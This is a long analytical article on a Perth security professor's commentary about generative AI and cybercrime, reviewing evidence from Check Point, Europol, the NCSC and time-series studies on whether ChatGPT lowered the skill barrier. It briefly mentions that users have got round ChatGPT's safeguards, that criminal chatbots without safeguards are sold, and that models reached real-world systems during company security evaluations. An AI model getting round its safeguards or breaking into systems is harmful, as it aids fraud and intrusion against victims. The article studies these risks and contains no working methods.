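# Paul Haskell-Dowland on generative AI and ChatGPT as tools for cybercriminals

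## Who Haskell-Dowland is and the question ChatGPT raised

Paul Haskell-Dowland is Professor of Cyber Security Practice at Edith Cowan University in Perth, Western Australia, and a frequent media commentator on cyber security. Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or sound on request. It became a pressing subject in his field at the end of November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public. Within weeks, security companies and then police warned that criminals could use it to write fraudulent emails and harmful programs. They worried that it would help experienced criminals work faster and enable people who had lacked the knowledge to commit cybercrime to do so.

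### Career and research

Haskell-Dowland earned a degree in computing and informatics from the University of Plymouth in England in 1998 and a doctorate there in 2004. According to The Conversation's *Paul Haskell-Dowland*, his author profile on a news site that publishes academics, he was Plymouth's associate head for computing from 2000 to 2016 and then moved to Perth as an associate dean. He is still an associate dean, but his responsibilities have changed. Edith Cowan University's *Professor Paul Haskell-Dowland* lists them as international and strategic partnerships, while Scimex's *Professor Paul Haskell-Dowland*, a profile for journalists from October 2025, gives his older title, which covers computing and security.

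Since 2022 he has also chaired Technical Committee 11, on security and privacy protection, of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), an umbrella body for national computing societies. The committee dates from 1984, has 14 working groups and holds a yearly conference. Haskell-Dowland became secretary of its working group on information security management in 2004. His position as chair is good evidence of his standing among security academics, though not of special knowledge of AI.

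His university credits him with more than 100 refereed papers. A large share concern authentication, or how a computer tells its rightful user from someone else. He and his colleagues tested passwords made of pictures and, later, a way for a smartwatch to recognise its wearer's walk. Related papers deal with misuse detection, in which a system builds a profile of how a person normally uses a phone or cloud storage account and flags marked departures from it as possible intrusions. He has also written on security education, including the quality of websites' password advice.

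None of the titles on the university's list of his publications, which runs to 2026, mentions language models, ChatGPT or generative AI. The closest are several papers on detecting anomalies in network traffic, a much older use of machine learning. A small research project of his for 2027 concerns inclusive AI for rural communities in Africa and Australia, but it is about access to technology, not crime. Some of the papers may discuss generative AI without mentioning it in the title, and the list may have gaps. Judging by this record, though, he is an experienced security academic who has not himself measured what criminals do with these systems.

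### Commentary and The Conversation

Most people who know Haskell-Dowland's work probably found it outside academic journals. Edith Cowan University says his articles in The Conversation have had more than four million readers. His older profile on the site gave a figure of three million, which placed him among its 50 most-read authors of all time in Australia and New Zealand, and in the top ten for 2021. The university also claims a "global audience reach" of more than four billion for his media appearances. That is about half the world's population, so the figure is presumably the combined audience of every outlet that carried him, and it doesn't show how many people heard him. The readership figure is more useful, although the university does not explain how it counts readers.

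The Conversation is a non-profit publisher that began in Melbourne in 2011. According to its *10 ways we are different*, academics and researchers write all the articles, and professional journalists help make them clear to general readers. Authors must disclose their expertise, funding and any conflicts of interest. Universities, research institutes, companies, foundations and readers fund the publisher, but funders have no say over editorial decisions.

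Other outlets may reprint The Conversation's articles for free. Its *Republishing guidelines* let them adjust an article for date, place and house style, but require them to get the author's approval for any material change and to credit the author and the author's institution. The publisher sends its articles to more than 22,000 sites and claims 42 million readers a month. An explainer by a professor in Perth can therefore appear nearly word for word in a newspaper on another continent, with the university credited.

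A typical article there, which he wrote with his colleague Jennifer Medbury in November 2023, is about LockBit, a cybercrime gang that had hacked some of the world's largest organisations. When he and his co-authors write a research paper, such as one on smartwatch authentication, they have to describe their method and data so that other specialists can check the result. In an explainer he uses what is already known to tell the public what it means for them, and a journalist reviews the text rather than a scientific referee. Either can be right or wrong, but readers should not treat a comment to the press as a research finding.

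### What a language model does, and why it suits fraud

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer it. Europol's *ChatGPT* (2023), a report by the European Union's police agency, describes two phases of training. In the first, the model learns the patterns of ordinary language and computer code by predicting missing words in an enormous collection of books, articles and websites. In the second, people's feedback on its answers adjusts it towards replies that users find helpful. To answer a request, the model predicts a likely next piece of text, adds it, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

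A good marketing email from a bank about a new account is polite and free of spelling mistakes, sounds like the bank, and gives the customer a reason to click today. Phishing messages pose as coming from a trusted sender to obtain passwords, money or access, and a good phishing email has the same qualities and could even have identical wording. The phishing email is a crime because of who sends it and who controls the website behind the link, and a model that drafts the wording has no sure way to check either.

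The same is true of code. Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take control of a computer, but many of its parts are ordinary. A program that encrypts files can protect a company's records or lock the company out of them. This makes it hard for vendors to build effective safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or that detect misuse. A request that states a criminal purpose is fairly easy to catch, but one that looks like routine office work is harder, and a vendor that blocked all such requests would also block most of the legitimate uses its customers pay for.

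Phishing is a form of social engineering, which means getting into a system or account by deceiving a person instead of defeating the technology. Criminals now use video and audio as well as text. Scamwatch, the Australian government's scam-warning service, describes criminals using AI to fake videos of celebrities or family members and to clone a voice from a few seconds of recording.

In this debate, the "skill barrier" is the knowledge a person needs to commit a given cybercrime. Commentators who say that AI "lowers the bar" mean that it reduces how much knowledge a person needs. A "criminal chatbot" is a language model that sellers market to offenders as free of safeguards. The Conversation has described two, WormGPT and FraudGPT.

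### The first warnings

ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and some criminals were already trying it out. Check Point Research, the research arm of the security company Check Point, published evidence of this criminal use in *OPWNAI* on 6 January 2023. The team had earlier used ChatGPT to produce every stage of a mock attack, from the deceptive email to remote control of the victim's computer. They then searched several underground hacking forums to find out whether criminals were doing anything similar, and described three cases.

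In the first, from 29 December, a forum member was using ChatGPT to recreate malware from published descriptions, and shared a program that collects common types of documents from a computer and sends them to the thief. The researchers examined the code and confirmed that it was a basic information stealer. It was carelessly written, because other people could access the stolen files in transit. The member already seemed technically skilled, and the researchers thought the posts were meant to teach less skilled criminals.

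A week earlier, a member using the name USDoD had posted an encryption script. He said it was the first script he had ever created and confirmed that OpenAI's software had helped him finish it. Check Point Research called it a hodgepodge of functions, all of which had innocent uses. It could, however, become ransomware if somebody repaired its faults, and criminals use ransomware to lock a victim's files and demand payment. USDoD had little programming skill, but he already sold stolen databases and access to companies that hackers had broken into.

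The third case, on New Year's Eve, was a discussion of how to build an online marketplace for illegal goods. The code shown looked up current cryptocurrency prices, which a lawful shop accepting cryptocurrency might also need to do. Other threads in early January were tamer still. Most were about selling AI-generated pictures through legitimate sites, though Check Point Research classified them as fraud.

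The researchers saw criminals experimenting and showing each other simple tools. They reported no victims of these programs, called the tools "pretty basic", and thought it too early to say whether ChatGPT would become a favourite on the dark web, the part of the internet where much of this trade takes place. They only predicted that more sophisticated criminals would in time make better use of AI. The cases are also fairly weak evidence that ChatGPT was turning novices into cybercriminals. Of the two posters whose background the researchers described, one could already program and the other was an established dealer in stolen data. USDoD's case does suggest that a criminal who could not write code could now produce some.

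Bruce Schneier, an American writer on security, made much the same point four days later in *ChatGPT-Written Malware* (2023). He did not think the code was very good, but he expected the technology to improve and thought it mattered because it gave less skilled hackers new capabilities.

Fortune (2023) reported in February that the British security company Darktrace had found little change in the number of attempted attacks on its customers in the month after ChatGPT reached one million users. Darktrace did see fewer malicious links in phishing emails, and it suggested that ChatGPT might be boosting scams that need no malicious code. The evidence is suggestive, but it covers one company's customers over one month, and ChatGPT may not have caused the change in tactics.

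Europol's warning followed on 27 March. Its Innovation Lab had held workshops in which specialists in organised crime, cybercrime, terrorism and other fields tested criminal uses of ChatGPT. They began with GPT-3.5, the model then open to the public, and repeated the tests on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month and described as less likely to produce harmful material. All the uses still worked on GPT-4, and some of the answers were more advanced.

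Europol was most concerned about fraud. Bad spelling and clumsy grammar had long given away many mass-produced phishing emails, but with ChatGPT a fraudster with only basic English could avoid both. ChatGPT could also answer a victim's replies in context and imitate a particular person's style, which is useful in business email compromise, where criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier, and in CEO fraud, where they pose as the boss. Europol thought criminals could produce such messages faster, more convincingly and in far greater numbers.

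Europol's specialists were more measured about malware. They said ChatGPT could produce only basic tools, such as fake web pages for phishing, but that this was a start for somebody with no technical knowledge. Europol also conceded that all the information ChatGPT provided was already freely available on the internet. Criminals benefited because they could ask follow-up questions and get specific steps, without having to search for and summarise the material themselves.

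All of this evidence showed what the software could do when specialists tested it, not how many crimes it had been used for. Europol wrote that malicious actors had quickly exploited ChatGPT to create malware, but the example it then gave was the mock attack by Check Point's researchers. Someone who read both warnings in spring 2023 therefore had less independent evidence of criminal use than it might have seemed.

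Europol also forecast that the tools would improve and that chatbots might be combined with convincing fake video. In an early description of the criminal chatbot, it said that "dark LLMs", language models without safeguards, might become an important criminal business. It judged the accuracy of existing detectors of machine-written text to be very low, citing an article in The Conversation.

A State of Hawaii website published Europol's announcement on 30 March under the title *The Criminal Use of ChatGPT* (2023), and on 4 May the Council of the European Union sent the full text of the warning to member states' delegations.

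Not every specialist agreed that the skill barrier had fallen far. In the interview *Can ChatGPT write malware?* (Laws, May 2023), the security researcher Matthew Luallen of the University of Illinois pointed out that anyone could already download malware from the internet. He argued that users had to supply a good deal of technical context to get anything useful from ChatGPT, and that the more context a request needed, the more likely it was that the user could have written the program unaided. His own experience partly undercuts this argument. Much of the code he got from the earlier version did not run, but he put GPT-4's success rate at about 95 per cent. When a program failed, he could give ChatGPT the error message and have it correct the code, which beginners had not been able to do themselves.

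## What Haskell-Dowland has said and advised

### The March 2023 warning about office software

Only one public statement by Haskell-Dowland on generative AI and crime is known, and it is mainly about office software. He and Mohiuddin Ahmed, a colleague in Perth, wrote *Google and Microsoft are bringing AI to Word, Excel, Gmail and more*, which The Conversation published on 21 March 2023. Five days earlier, Microsoft had announced Copilot, an assistant for Word, Excel, Outlook and its other office programs, and Google had just described similar plans for Gmail and Docs. The article mentioned ChatGPT only in passing, as an already hugely popular tool that had raised concerns about bias.

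Microsoft said Copilot would summarise documents, find trends in spreadsheets and help write emails, drawing on a user's files, messages, calendar and contacts. It needs full access to this material, because it can't reduce a 16-page document to a page of bullet points without first analysing the text. Ahmed and Haskell-Dowland thought criminals could exploit the same ability, and warned that such tools "could make it much easier for cybercriminals to bleed victims dry". Somebody looking for particular data might once have had to go through hundreds of files or emails, but could now get the assistant to collect and extract it. For example, a thief with the password to an accountant's work account could ask for a list of clients and their bank details instead of reading years of correspondence.

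Check Point Research and Europol focused mostly on the earlier stages of a crime, such as writing the phishing email or the malware. Ahmed and Haskell-Dowland's example makes most sense if the criminal already has access to the victim's account, and it is about speed more than skill. Ahmed and Haskell-Dowland did not claim that AI would turn people without technical knowledge into cybercriminals.

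They were inconsistent about how sure they were. They wrote that the tools "could" help criminals, and in the next sentence that criminals "can now" use them this way, although Microsoft was still testing Copilot with just 20 customers and had given no price or release date. They cited no case of a criminal using such an assistant, and no test of one. Their reasoning is plausible, since a better search tool helps whoever controls the account. But a thief could already type "invoice" or "password" into an email program's search box, so the gain was probably smaller than they suggested by comparing the tools with trawling through hundreds of files.

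The authors were also concerned that neither company had mentioned an offline version, so users would have to put their material online. The authors thought material was at greater risk of a breach there than on a user's own computer. But they had also pointed out that the assistants would run on cloud services where customers' data was already stored. The extra risk would therefore fall mainly on people who moved files online to use the assistants.

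Ahmed and Haskell-Dowland also disliked giving the world's biggest corporations more ways to collect and combine people's data. Microsoft and Google had both said they did not train their underlying models on customers' private content. Ahmed and Haskell-Dowland thought this was true for now, but that the rush to develop such tools might tempt companies to change their position.

Haskell-Dowland had raised privacy concerns before. CSCAN, a security research group linked to his former university in Plymouth, keeps a dated list of his articles for The Conversation. It includes an August 2022 article about the prospect of Amazon getting access to maps of people's homes by buying the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners. No earlier article on the list clearly anticipates his warning about criminals using generative AI.

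He doesn't seem to have followed it up either. The seven later articles there, the last from November 2023, cover other subjects, including data breaches at a cancer centre, a telephone network failure and the LockBit gang. He sat on a panel about the future of cyber security ten days after the Copilot article appeared, and in early 2024 he gave talks in Sri Lanka and India called "Simple Errors=Serious Consequences". He may have discussed AI at any of these events, but their titles give no sign of it. A single statement isn't enough to show whether he became more or less worried once AI office assistants were in wide use.

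Route Fifty, an American news site for state and local government, also reprinted the article in slightly altered form as *Google and Microsoft are bringing AI to Word, Excel, Gmail and more* (2023). The reprint had a summary line about criminals stealing "personal data posted online". A reader could take that to mean public posts on social media, but the authors meant private files and emails.

Two months later, The New Daily (2023), an Australian news site, reported Ahmed's broader claim that services such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard were helping criminals launch "more sophisticated attacks" on Australians. He called AI-assisted scams another form of social engineering. Those comments were Ahmed's alone, and Haskell-Dowland, who co-wrote one article with him, may not share Ahmed's views.

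### Phishing, scams and malware

In their discussion of security, Ahmed and Haskell-Dowland did not consider whether AI would help criminals write phishing messages, run scams or produce malware. Haskell-Dowland has written about all three as ordinary crimes, mostly before ChatGPT existed. These articles show his views on the crimes but not his opinion of AI.

In June 2021, Haskell-Dowland and his colleague Nathalie Collins warned about tax fraud as the Australian financial year was ending. That September, he and Ismini Vasileiou of De Montfort University wrote about the fake "missed parcel" phishing texts then reaching Australians in large numbers. In July 2022, he wrote alone about five kinds of scam that had increased sharply the year before. According to the summary on CSCAN's list, these scams relied on human nature, and criminals were increasingly using technology to carry them out.

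His writing on malware is mostly about ransomware, and it is more useful for the question of skill. In July 2021 he, Roberto Musotto and Brianna O'Shea described five criminal organisations in an article for The Conversation, which CSCAN reproduces in full. One of them, DarkSide, had attacked the Colonial Pipeline in the United States that May and shut down its fuel distribution. DarkSide sold ransomware as a service, carrying out attacks for hidden clients and sharing the profits with them. According to the article, such groups also ran online forums for people who wanted to improve their criminal skills. Someone on a forum might learn to combine ransomware with a denial-of-service attack, which floods a company's systems with traffic. The ransomware would stop the company working on existing orders while the flood blocked new ones.

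He returned to this business model in November 2023 in the LockBit article with Jennifer Medbury. Aspiring criminals signed up to LockBit's scheme, and the gang took a cut. His account of the model had changed little in more than two years. It also implies that even before ChatGPT came out, the skill barrier was lower than it looked, because offenders could hire or rent ransomware instead of writing it. Haskell-Dowland and his co-authors did not make that comparison with AI themselves.

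The 2021 article also helps explain why quick access to stolen files could be so valuable. It described how the Russian-based group FIN7 could extort money from a victim and then sell the same data to somebody else. FIN7 was also alleged to have targeted companies that filed documents with the American financial regulator, and to have traded shares on the confidential information. A thief with that plan needs to find a few important documents among many dull ones, and Ahmed and Haskell-Dowland later feared that office assistants would speed up that search.

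### Advice to users

Haskell-Dowland's practical advice comes from articles other than the Copilot one, which lists no precautions for users, and much of it is about passwords. In September 2020 he and O'Shea warned that a computer could guess more than 100 billion passwords a second, and that one website tracking stolen passwords listed over 10 billion compromised accounts. In January 2022 he and Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University recommended a password manager, a program that creates and remembers a different password for each account. They advised people who did not want one to at least have a strong, separate login for each of their financial, social and work accounts, so that a thief who got one password could not use it on the rest.

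In September 2022, Haskell-Dowland and Steven Furnell of the University of Nottingham wrote that even password managers did not completely remove the risk, and discussed Apple's new passkeys as a possible replacement for passwords. A passkey is a secret stored on the user's device that proves the user's identity to the real website, so the user has no password to type into a fake one. This is the clearest change in his advice, and new technology explains it. Passkeys are also relevant to the danger he later described with Ahmed, because a thief has to get into an account before using its assistant to search it.

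Haskell-Dowland had already studied the quality of official advice on passwords. In *Good guidance or mistaken misdirection*, Furnell and Haskell-Dowland (2020) examined a series of national cyber security websites, many with government support, that the public in each country was likely to rely on. They drew up 11 criteria for choosing and managing passwords and rated whether each site covered them fully or only in part. The guidance varied considerably in scope and quality. Some sites left out important points, and some gave advice that could mislead people.

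The study is a good reason not to assume that government advice is sound. However, its assessment was qualitative, so the ratings depended on the authors' criteria and judgement. They also did not measure whether people followed the guidance or whether those who did lost fewer accounts.

In September 2019 Haskell-Dowland and Leslie Sikos told iPhone owners to update their software after news that malware could get in through the Safari browser. In November 2023 he and Vasileiou explained that merchants could legally take card details over the phone, but that giving them was still risky for customers.

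### Advice to organisations and vendors

Haskell-Dowland's most direct advice to organisations is about how they treat their staff. In February 2021 he wrote with Collins and Jeff Volkheimer of Duke University about encouraging safe behaviour at work. They thought employees were right to be reluctant to share passwords or post a team password in a group chat, but that mocking colleagues who did so was unlikely to help.

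The July 2021 article on ransomware gives organisations a reason not to pay. Its authors said that hackers tended to return to victims who had paid once and ask for more, because those victims were more likely to pay again. They did not say that organisations should never pay, and an organisation that can't recover its files any other way may still decide to. Haskell-Dowland and Ahmed also gave organisations no instructions about Copilot, such as which files it should be able to read.

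His research with Furnell and Najem Mahmoud, a doctoral student he supervised, supports the view that blaming users achieves little. They argued that people often forget their security training by the time they have to make a decision, and that software should give them the relevant information at that moment. In *Towards targeted security awareness raising* (Mahmoud, Furnell and Haskell-Dowland, 2017), they tested this in an experiment on choosing Wi-Fi networks. Participants saw one of four types of screen. One imitated the standard Windows list of networks, while others added security ratings and further guidance.

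Participants who saw more security information made noticeably better choices, though still far from perfect ones. Without it, people tended to connect to networks with familiar names or names that resembled them. The software did not stop anyone from choosing an unsafe network, so the improvement came from the information alone. This is encouraging evidence for showing warnings when people make a decision, but choosing a network is simpler than judging whether an email is genuine.

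A year later the same team applied the idea to phishing. In *Design principles and guidelines for targeted security awareness*, Mahmoud, Furnell and Haskell-Dowland (2018) worked on rules for presenting security information. Under these rules, software should explain the risk and recommend what to do while the user is doing the task, but leave the choice to the user. The team checked existing applications against the rules and found room for improvement. They then used an email notification design to show how software could help people spot phishing. This design was an illustration, so the Wi-Fi result does not establish how many phishing messages it would help people catch.

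The team wanted software to provide this kind of guidance by default, so the 2018 paper is Haskell-Dowland's most concrete advice to software companies. He has said much less to generative AI vendors. In the Copilot article, he and Ahmed wrote that the new assistants could greatly increase productivity "as long as security isn't an afterthought". They did not say what safeguards Microsoft or Google should add, or how an assistant might distinguish an employee from a thief using the employee's account.

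## Whether generative AI has made cybercrime easier

Ahmed and Haskell-Dowland worried mainly that AI would save criminals time. Other commentators claimed that it would let people with no technical knowledge commit crimes they previously couldn't. Some security researchers thought the early warnings were exaggerated.

### New criminals, old criminals or hype

The academics Brendan Walker-Munro, Oli Buckley and Jason Nurse are among those who have argued that AI opens cybercrime to unskilled people. The best argument for this view is that cybercrime requires several different things, and a language model can supply whichever one a person lacks. Someone who wants to steal passwords from a Danish company, for example, needs good Danish, a believable website and some idea of how to use the passwords afterwards. Lacking any one of these used to be enough to stop a beginner.

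Britain's National Crime Agency supports this view. Its summary of serious and organised crime, *The SOC Threat in 2026* (2026), describes AI tools as "lowering barriers to entry" for people with limited technical expertise. But the agency does not estimate how many such people have turned to crime, and the uses of AI it calls most visible are the production of child sexual abuse material and more effective fraud, which already attracted many criminals before 2022.

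Criminal chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT seemed to strengthen the case that generative AI has made cybercrime easier. But their sellers' advertisements are poor evidence of what the products could do, because a buyer who gets a useless hacking tool is unlikely to complain to the police.

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher behind the MalwareTech blog, thought the early claims about ChatGPT were overblown. The sceptics' strongest argument is that a shortage of malware or well-written emails was not what held criminals back. Criminals could already download or rent malware, and badly written phishing emails had been catching people for decades. A beginner with a working program still had to get it onto somebody's computer, avoid detection and make money from it, and in 2023 a chatbot was little help with most of that.

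The British security company Sophos studied criminal forums and found many members unimpressed by the new tools, which supported the sceptics. The study is a useful check on Check Point Research's three cases from the winter of 2022–23, because researchers who search forums for criminals using ChatGPT will probably find some even if the practice is rare. The general mood of a forum is a better guide to how many members think ChatGPT is worth the trouble. But forums only show what criminals are willing to discuss in front of strangers, and a gang with a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret. Both studies are also dated, since the models that disappointed forum members in 2023 wrote much worse code than current models do.

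A third group of commentators thinks AI mostly helps existing criminals work faster and on a larger scale. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) leans this way. Burrows (2026), in *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, reported the main judgement of the NCSC's latest annual review, that AI is highly likely to increase the scale and efficiency of hostile operations, but that attackers are more likely to use it to improve existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. Ahmed and Haskell-Dowland's warning about searching stolen mailboxes also fits this view.

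These views can be reconciled, since AI could have done little for beginners in 2023 and a good deal for them by 2026, while helping professionals throughout. But if AI is creating new criminals, there should be more offenders, whereas if it is speeding up existing ones, each offender should be responsible for more attacks. Most of the available figures only give the total number of attacks, which would rise in either case.

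### Was skill ever the obstacle?

Ordinary mass phishing did not take much skill. The sender needed a passable message and a long list of addresses, and could succeed even if nearly everyone ignored the message. Targeted phishing takes hours per victim, because the criminal has to find out where the victim works, whom the victim trusts and what kind of request would seem normal. This limited how many people a criminal could target in this way.

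AI reduces that work considerably. *Phishing Attacks in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a systematic review from the University of Wollongong in Australia, covers 116 papers on phishing and the human weaknesses it exploits. In one of them, researchers tested a system that used a language model to write and refine targeted phishing emails. The system greatly reduced cost and effort, and its emails were often more effective than those written by people. This is good evidence that AI removes a limit that effort places on fraudsters, which helps experienced ones at least as much as beginners.

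The effect on malware is harder to judge. Writing a new program took skill, but criminals without that skill could rent one. In 2023 Matthew Luallen argued, reasonably at the time, that people who could get useful code out of ChatGPT hardly needed its help. That argument is much weaker now that models can carry out long technical tasks from a short instruction.

The clearest sign of the change comes from the AI companies' own tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Such methods require persistence rather than brilliance, and software can keep trying for a long time. However, some of the world's richest technology companies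 ran these evaluations, and the results do not show that an amateur with a subscription could do the same.

Real attacks in Britain also tend to be basic. According to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026), the NCSC found that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 used known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials or social engineering. For large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Sceptics can point out that criminals don't need AI for any of this, but familiar methods are also the ones a beginner could most easily carry out with a model's help. The figures don't show which attackers had such help.

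### Counting attacks before and after ChatGPT

In *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, University of Cincinnati researchers Luu and Samuel (2025) tested whether reports of malicious activity rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Their main source was AbuseIPDB, a website where system administrators report internet addresses that appear to be involved in hacking, spam and similar activity. The site publishes only the latest 30 days of data, so they recovered older copies from a web archive. They collected 464,190,074 reports from January 2022 to October 2023.

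They analysed these as an interrupted time series. In this method, researchers fit a trend to the figures before an event, and then estimate how far the figures jumped at the event and whether the trend changed afterwards. Their model was:

weekly reports = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × release + β₃ × time since release + error

Here "release" is 0 before ChatGPT came out and 1 afterwards, so β₁ is the weekly trend before the release, β₂ is the immediate jump and β₃ is the change in the trend. Luu and Samuel ran the same analysis on 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams made to another website, Chainabuse, between January 2021 and October 2023.

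| Estimate (weekly reports) | AbuseIPDB: malicious addresses | Chainabuse: cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Trend before the release | +14,110 a week (not significant) | +4 a week |
| Jump at the release | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| Change in trend afterwards | −16,670 a week (not significant) | +10 a week |

In the model, reports of malicious addresses rose by 1.12 million a week after the release, an increase of roughly a quarter from about 4.6 million a week just before it. The increase is very unlikely to be random noise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 625,000 to 1.61 million.

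The data only weakly support a lasting increase in malicious activity in general. Luu and Samuel called the later decline of about 16,000 a week trivial beside the jump, but after 47 weeks it would have closed about 70 per cent of the gap between the actual reports and the number the old trend predicted. The estimate is too uncertain to be sure that this happened.

Reports of cryptocurrency scams jumped and then kept rising faster than before, which seems to show a more lasting effect. Luu and Samuel checked this with a second statistical model that controlled for the price of Bitcoin and for the tendency of each week's figure to resemble the last. The jump remained, at about 700 reports a week, but the faster growth was no longer statistically significant.

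Even a solid jump would not prove that ChatGPT caused it. The method cannot separate the effect of the release from that of any other lasting change at about the same time. In cryptocurrency, an obvious candidate is the collapse of the exchange FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before the release. The collapse may have prompted both new scams and more reports of old ones. AbuseIPDB's users can connect their security systems to the site, so a few large organisations joining or changing their settings could have raised the number of reports without any increase in crime. Luu and Samuel also expected the increase in reports to include fairly harmless activity such as web scraping, the automated copying of web pages.

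A control series would have helped. This is a second set of figures that the same outside events would affect but ChatGPT would not. If it had also jumped that week, ChatGPT would be an unlikely explanation. Luu and Samuel mentioned that a control series can strengthen the method but did not use one, and they advised caution about inferring cause.

It is also hard to see how criminals could have learned to use ChatGPT quickly enough to raise malicious traffic worldwide by a quarter almost as soon as it was released. Its code often failed, and the first criminal experiments that Check Point Research described dated from late December. A slower rise over the following year would have been more convincing, but the AbuseIPDB data do not show one.

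### Warnings and attacks in 2026

In January 2024 the NCSC thought it almost certain that AI would make cyber attacks more frequent and more damaging within two years. In May 2025 it expected AI to keep making parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. In autumn 2026 it published a new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028, alongside its annual review. In the review, the NCSC made its most specific prediction so far, that it is "highly likely" that ransomware built with AI-powered malware will hit critical national infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" for a probability of roughly 80 to 90 per cent.

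So far the increase is hard to see. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that the most advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued security patches at record rates, but Martin reported that by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This gives the sceptics some support, but three months is a short time, victims often discover break-ins late, and the patches may have prevented attacks.

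There are also good reasons to expect attackers to benefit more than defenders. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued that an attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, which an automated system needs if it is to improve. Defenders rarely get one. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, but defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down the company, so a person has to approve each step.

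The NCSC's expectation that AI will mostly improve old techniques may prove too cautious. In the week before the review came out, governments and companies were rushing to fix two critical flaws that had been discovered with the help of AI. The flaws were in a programming language that Burrows described as vital to 70 per cent of the world's websites. In a blog post the agency published in December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Haigh (2026) argued that the progress of the most advanced models changed the risk for every organisation. However, the forecasts are about attackers' capabilities, which could grow quickly even if the number of victims does not.

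The best recent Australian figures measure worry about AI-enabled crime. Voce, Voce and Morgan (2026), in *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes*, analysed a survey of 6,292 adult internet users for the Australian Institute of Criminology. Half (49.7 per cent) were worried about becoming victims of a crime involving AI, and 18.7 per cent thought this was likely within a year. More than a third (38.5 per cent) thought somebody would use AI-generated hacking or malware code against them or someone they knew. These figures do not show how many people became victims, and they date from July and August 2024, well before the current models.

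People who had used more than three kinds of AI app were less worried than those who had used fewer or none. They may have understood the technology better or just been more comfortable with it. The difference matters for people who write public warnings, because Voce and colleagues cited earlier research in which fear of online crime led people to avoid internet banking and shopping but not to take more precautions.

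### Spelling mistakes and other warning signs

The Wollongong review agrees with Europol that criminals can now avoid the bad spelling and clumsy grammar that used to give them away. Good writing is therefore no longer a sign that an email from a bank is genuine, though misspellings are still suspicious.

Better writing does not change the other signs of a scam email. Email filters check whether the sender's address matches the reply address, where the links lead and whether the message contains code. A scammer who wants a password or an urgent payment also still has to ask for it.

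The Phish Scale, a grading system described in the review, is useful for understanding what AI does change. It rates how hard a phishing email is to detect by counting visible clues, such as spelling mistakes and artificial urgency, and judging how relevant the email seems to its recipient. A language model can make the email harder to detect by removing some of the clues and making the message more relevant.

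Knowledge doesn't always protect people from phishing. These attacks work by hurrying people into responding before they think, and many people trust anything that seems to come from a manager. *Phishing Attacks in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* cites one study in which people who knew a lot about computers were more susceptible, and another that attributed this to overconfidence. Training helps a little. In one experiment with simulated phishing by email and text message, it reduced visits to the fake sites from 16 to 12 per cent. At that rate, about 120 people in an organisation with 1,000 employees would still visit the site.

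The review offers limited evidence on whether AI has made cybercrime easier. It covers papers from 2000 onwards, and much of what it reports about human behaviour comes from experiments with phishing messages written by people. Its account of AI is largely about what criminals could do. The review also reports that Australians lost about A$20.5 million to phishing in 2024 and A$6.1 million in January 2025 alone, more than three times the 2024 monthly average. These figures do not show that AI caused the increase, because they do not separate scams that used AI from the rest, and a few large thefts can distort a single month.

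### Safeguards when anyone can run a model

The safeguards on vendor-hosted chatbots are imperfect, and the Wollongong review notes that users have found ways round ChatGPT's. But the safeguards still hinder impatient beginners, who were the main concern of the warnings about a falling skill barrier.

Open-weight models are a much bigger problem. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. The developer can't see what people ask it or cut anybody off. Luu and Samuel argue that rules written for companies and institutions therefore miss an important part of the risk. They point out that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than 1.7 million customised models when they wrote. The great majority presumably have nothing to do with crime, so the figure is better evidence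 of how difficult supervision would be than of how many criminals use them.

A developer could still limit what an open-weight model learns about cyberattacks by leaving material about them out of its training data. But a model's hacking ability probably comes mostly from general skill at programming and reasoning, which no company wants to remove. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have downloaded or stop them from training those copies further.

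Luu and Samuel want websites that host models to take more responsibility, and suggest that a reputation for helping criminals would be bad for business. Stricter hosting might make the most blatant criminal models harder to find, but it would do little about an ordinary, capable model that somebody has already downloaded.
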